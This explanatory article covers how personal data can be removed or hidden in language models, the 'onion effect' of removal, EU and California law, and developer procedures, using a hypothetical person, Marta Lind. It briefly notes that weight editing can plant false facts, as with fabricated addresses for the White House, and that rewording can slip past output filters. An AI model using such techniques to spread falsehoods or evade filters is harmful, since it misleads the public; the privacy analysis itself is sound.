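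A model that declined to answer would avoid these problems, but Ha and colleagues argue that a refusal leaves the true fact in the model, where someone could extract it. A developer could overwrite the address in the weights and also have the chatbot decline to give any address.

People can use the same technique to spread lies. With only five sentences each, the researchers made two open models give false addresses for the White House and the British prime minister's residence. OpenAI's fine-tuning service rejected some of their sentences about famous people and buildings, but an open model has no such check. A company that offers Whiteout would need to verify each request carefully, or a politician could use it to falsify a date that voters have a right to know.

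### Blocking the answer

A filter on the chatbot's output is the quickest remedy. A developer can add Marta's address to a list within hours and correct a mistake just as fast. But the company must keep her address to recognise it. If the filter blocks her name instead, it also blocks answers about everyone else called Marta Lind. Rewording may also get past the filter.

Blocking is still worth requesting first. It reduces the personal data an ordinary user can get while the developer works on a more lasting remedy. It can also stop the chatbot from revealing an address it finds by search, which no change to the weights can do.

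### When one removal exposes someone else

Removing one person's data can make a model reveal another's. In *Privacy Ripple Effects from Adding or Removing Personal Information*, Borkar, Jagielski and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned an older model, GPT-2 XL, on encyclopedia text to which they had added Enron email addresses, each appearing once. They gave the model 25,000 prompts, deleted from the training text every address it produced, and fine-tuned the original model again. The same prompts then produced addresses that had not come out before. No more appeared after four rounds of removal.

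Chance differences between training runs don't explain the newly exposed addresses. The researchers trained five more models without removing anything, and the models trained after a removal revealed more addresses than these in every comparison. Deleting a random tenth of the addresses also exposed new ones. The first model could already predict the newly exposed addresses fairly easily, so they were probably close to appearing from the start. Researchers call this the onion effect, because removing one layer of addresses exposes another.

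People may still have good reason to remove their data. In a related experiment, adding more people's addresses made earlier ones up to about 7.5 times as easy to extract. A model trained on the full set leaked 283 addresses, while one trained on half of it leaked 57. Training on less personal data therefore means fewer leaks overall, but a particular removal can still harm a few people who didn't request it.

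Later training can also make a model reveal an address that it didn't reveal in an earlier test. Borkar and colleagues found 177 cases in which an address emerged only after the model had trained on more text, often text with similar names. When they deleted the overlapping names from that text, only 10 of the 177 still emerged. If a developer fine-tunes a model on a customer list with many people named Marta, the model might reveal Marta Lind's address for the first time.

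The study covered only email addresses, which share names and domains, and only removal by retraining. *Revisiting Privacy Leakage in Machine Unlearning* (2026) found a similar effect with five unlearning algorithms. They made it easier to tell whether a remaining record had been in the training data, which is less serious than revealing what the record contains. A developer should therefore test a sample of other people's details before and after each batch of removals.

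### Whether weights contain personal data

If a model's weights contain personal data, Marta's GDPR rights to erasure and correction apply to the model itself. Otherwise, they cover only the training data, the prompts and the answers, and a filter might be enough to satisfy her request.

In the EDPB's *Opinion 28/2024* (2024), the board of Europe's data protection authorities rejected a general answer either way. It found that information from training data may remain "absorbed" in a model's parameters even when the developer never meant the model to reveal it. A model counts as anonymous only if two likelihoods are insignificant for every person in the training data:

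- that someone could extract their personal data directly from the model
- that someone could obtain it through queries, whether or not they were trying to

Authorities must consider every means that the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use to extract personal data from the model, taking into account the cost, the time and the available technology. This test is demanding, since one person's extractable address could be enough to fail it. It also makes the recovery experiments legally relevant, because a model that reveals no personal data when questioned directly may still fail if someone has its weights.

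The EDPB's opinion also covers models that a developer trained unlawfully. If such a model still contains personal data, authorities decide case by case whether its later use is lawful, and another company should check how the developer made it before deploying it. If the developer can show that the model is now anonymous, the GDPR does not apply to its later operation unless that operation involves personal data. The opinion guides national authorities but is not a court ruling.

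Hamburg's data protection authority argued in July 2024 that a language model stores only fragments of words and the statistical relations between them, not information about people. On this view, people can exercise their rights over a system's inputs and outputs but not over the model, as Simmons & Simmons' *Do LLMs actually store data?* explains. Denmark's authority had also assumed in 2023 that a model is not itself personal data, according to Francis, Do and Gray's *Do LLMs Contain Personal Information?*

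The Hamburg argument doesn't show that a model holds no personal data. A compressed file doesn't contain readable sentences either, yet anyone with the right software can recover them. The memorization tests show that a model can reproduce some phone numbers and addresses exactly, whatever form they take in its weights. The law firm VISCHER (2024) takes a middle position, that a model holds personal data for those who are reasonably likely to use a prompt that brings it out. Marta's address might then be personal data for someone who knows her name, but not for a company that uses the same model only to sort invoices.

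The EU Court of Justice moved in a similar direction in *EDPS v SRB*. According to Lewis Silkin (2025), it held that whether coded records are personal data can depend on who holds them and whether the holder can identify the people in them. The European Commission proposed changing the definition of personal data in November 2025, but BRCC (2026) reported in March that a leaked draft from the member states dropped the change.

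Judges in copyright cases disagree about whether a model's weights store the works it was trained on. A Munich court accepted that song lyrics can become embedded in a model's weights and remain retrievable, according to Bird & Bird's *Landmark ruling of the Munich Regional Court (GEMA v OpenAI)*. DWF (2025) reports that an English judge held that an image model's weights do not store the works used in training. Neither ruling decides what data protection law requires.

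### Accuracy and enforcement

The GDPR's accuracy principle could help people when a model invents things about them. After ChatGPT falsely called a Norwegian man a murderer, noyb filed a complaint asking the data protection authority to order OpenAI to delete the false output and fine-tune the model. The Irish authority took over the case in June 2025, and it was still pending ten months after noyb filed the complaint. OpenAI replied that the complaint concerned an earlier version of ChatGPT, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre.

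The principle is a problem for Whiteout, which would deliberately produce wrong birth dates like the one noyb complained about in 2024. The person's own request matters morally, but regulators have not yet said whether it changes the legal position.

Enforcement has been weak so far. Italy's authority fined OpenAI €15 million in 2024 over its handling of personal data, but a court in Rome annulled the decision in March 2026, according to the Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe*. However, Francis and colleagues quote an EDPB task force's view that "technical impossibility cannot be invoked to justify non-compliance", so developers can't simply plead that removal is too difficult.

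### California's AB 1008

Since January 2025, California's AB 1008 has recognised that personal information can exist in "artificial intelligence systems that are capable of outputting personal information". An earlier draft referred to "the model weights of artificial neural networks". The bill's author agreed to the new wording after industry groups objected that weights contain no personal data, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1008 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2024).

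The change matters because a "system" can include the filters around a model. According to Francis and colleagues, a legislative analysis suggests that a company could honour a deletion request by filtering inputs and outputs, leaving the person's data out of training, fine-tuning the model, or editing its parameters directly. A company could therefore argue that blocking Marta's address with a filter is enough. That argument would be much weaker if a regulator decided that the model itself contains the address, because the address would remain in the model and the filter would hold a second copy.

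AB 1008 would do little to protect Marta's address even if she lived in California. The bill's author also dropped a clause that would have ended the exemption for publicly available information that companies scrape from the web, so an address from a property deed remains exempt, as it is under DROP.

### What developers do with requests

Developers mostly offer to change answers, not weights. MIT Technology Review's *AI聊天机器人正在泄露人们的真实电话号码*, a Chinese version of Guo's May 2026 report on leaked phone numbers, describes the three main companies' procedures:

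| Company | What a person can request | Limits |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | Removal of personal data from ChatGPT's answers | May refuse if it has a lawful reason, and weighs the public interest |
| Google | An end to the use of their data, or a correction to Gemini's answers | Depends on the privacy law where they live |
| Anthropic | No clear procedure for removal from training data | Explains how it uses personal data in training |

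Even a company with a procedure for handling privacy requests can take weeks to respond. The Israeli developer whose number Gemini gave out contacted Google on 17 March. He heard nothing until 4 May, 48 days later, when Google asked for documents he had already sent. A Reddit user was still getting unwanted calls after asking Google to block his number.

Jennifer King, a privacy researcher at Stanford, told MIT Technology Review that she had no idea whether any company had gone back through its scraped data to reduce the personal information in it. She suggested that developers could at least remove everything that looks like a phone number, but added that none had been willing to say they do this.

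A request should therefore be specific. Marta should give the model's name, the date, the question and the answer, say whether search was on, and include a screenshot. As with brokers, she should give no new personal details. She should ask separately for three remedies: blocking the answer now, removing her pages from future training data, and changing the current model. If the company agrees, it should say which of these it has done.

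### When a removal is done

Assessors need a test from before the removal. If the model never gave Marta's address more often than chance, its silence afterwards proves nothing. Staufer suggests using such tests to work out what each person's forget set should contain. After the removal, an assessor can check the following:

- **Access.** The fact stays hidden with web search off, through the API as well as the app, and in every language in which records about the person exist. The questions should include paraphrases and descriptions that don't use her name. If the model accepts images, the assessor should test her photograph too.
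- **Comparison.** The model gives the true fact no more often than a model that never saw it would. Outsiders rarely have such a model, so they can use invented people with similar names instead.
- **Recovery.** The fact does not return after further training. The developer, or a laboratory it trusts, should run this test on a private copy and publish only the general result. It matters most for open models.
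- **Other people.** The model reveals no more about other volunteers, especially those with similar names or email addresses.
- **Other knowledge.** The model still answers ordinary questions, including harmless ones about the person that she wants it to answer.
- **Durability.** The fact stays hidden after each update and in the next model.

Passing all these tests would not prove that every trace of the data had gone. *What Does It Mean to Forget a Person?* (2026), which introduces a benchmark for models that handle both text and images, warns that a low leakage score shows only that the test's questions failed to recover the information. *Behavioral Forgetting Is Not Privacy in Machine Unlearning* recommends stating which routes to the information a test covered. An outside assessor of a closed model might be able to write "the API did not give the address in 60 attempts in English and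 Swedish, with search off", but could not conclude that the model had forgotten the address.
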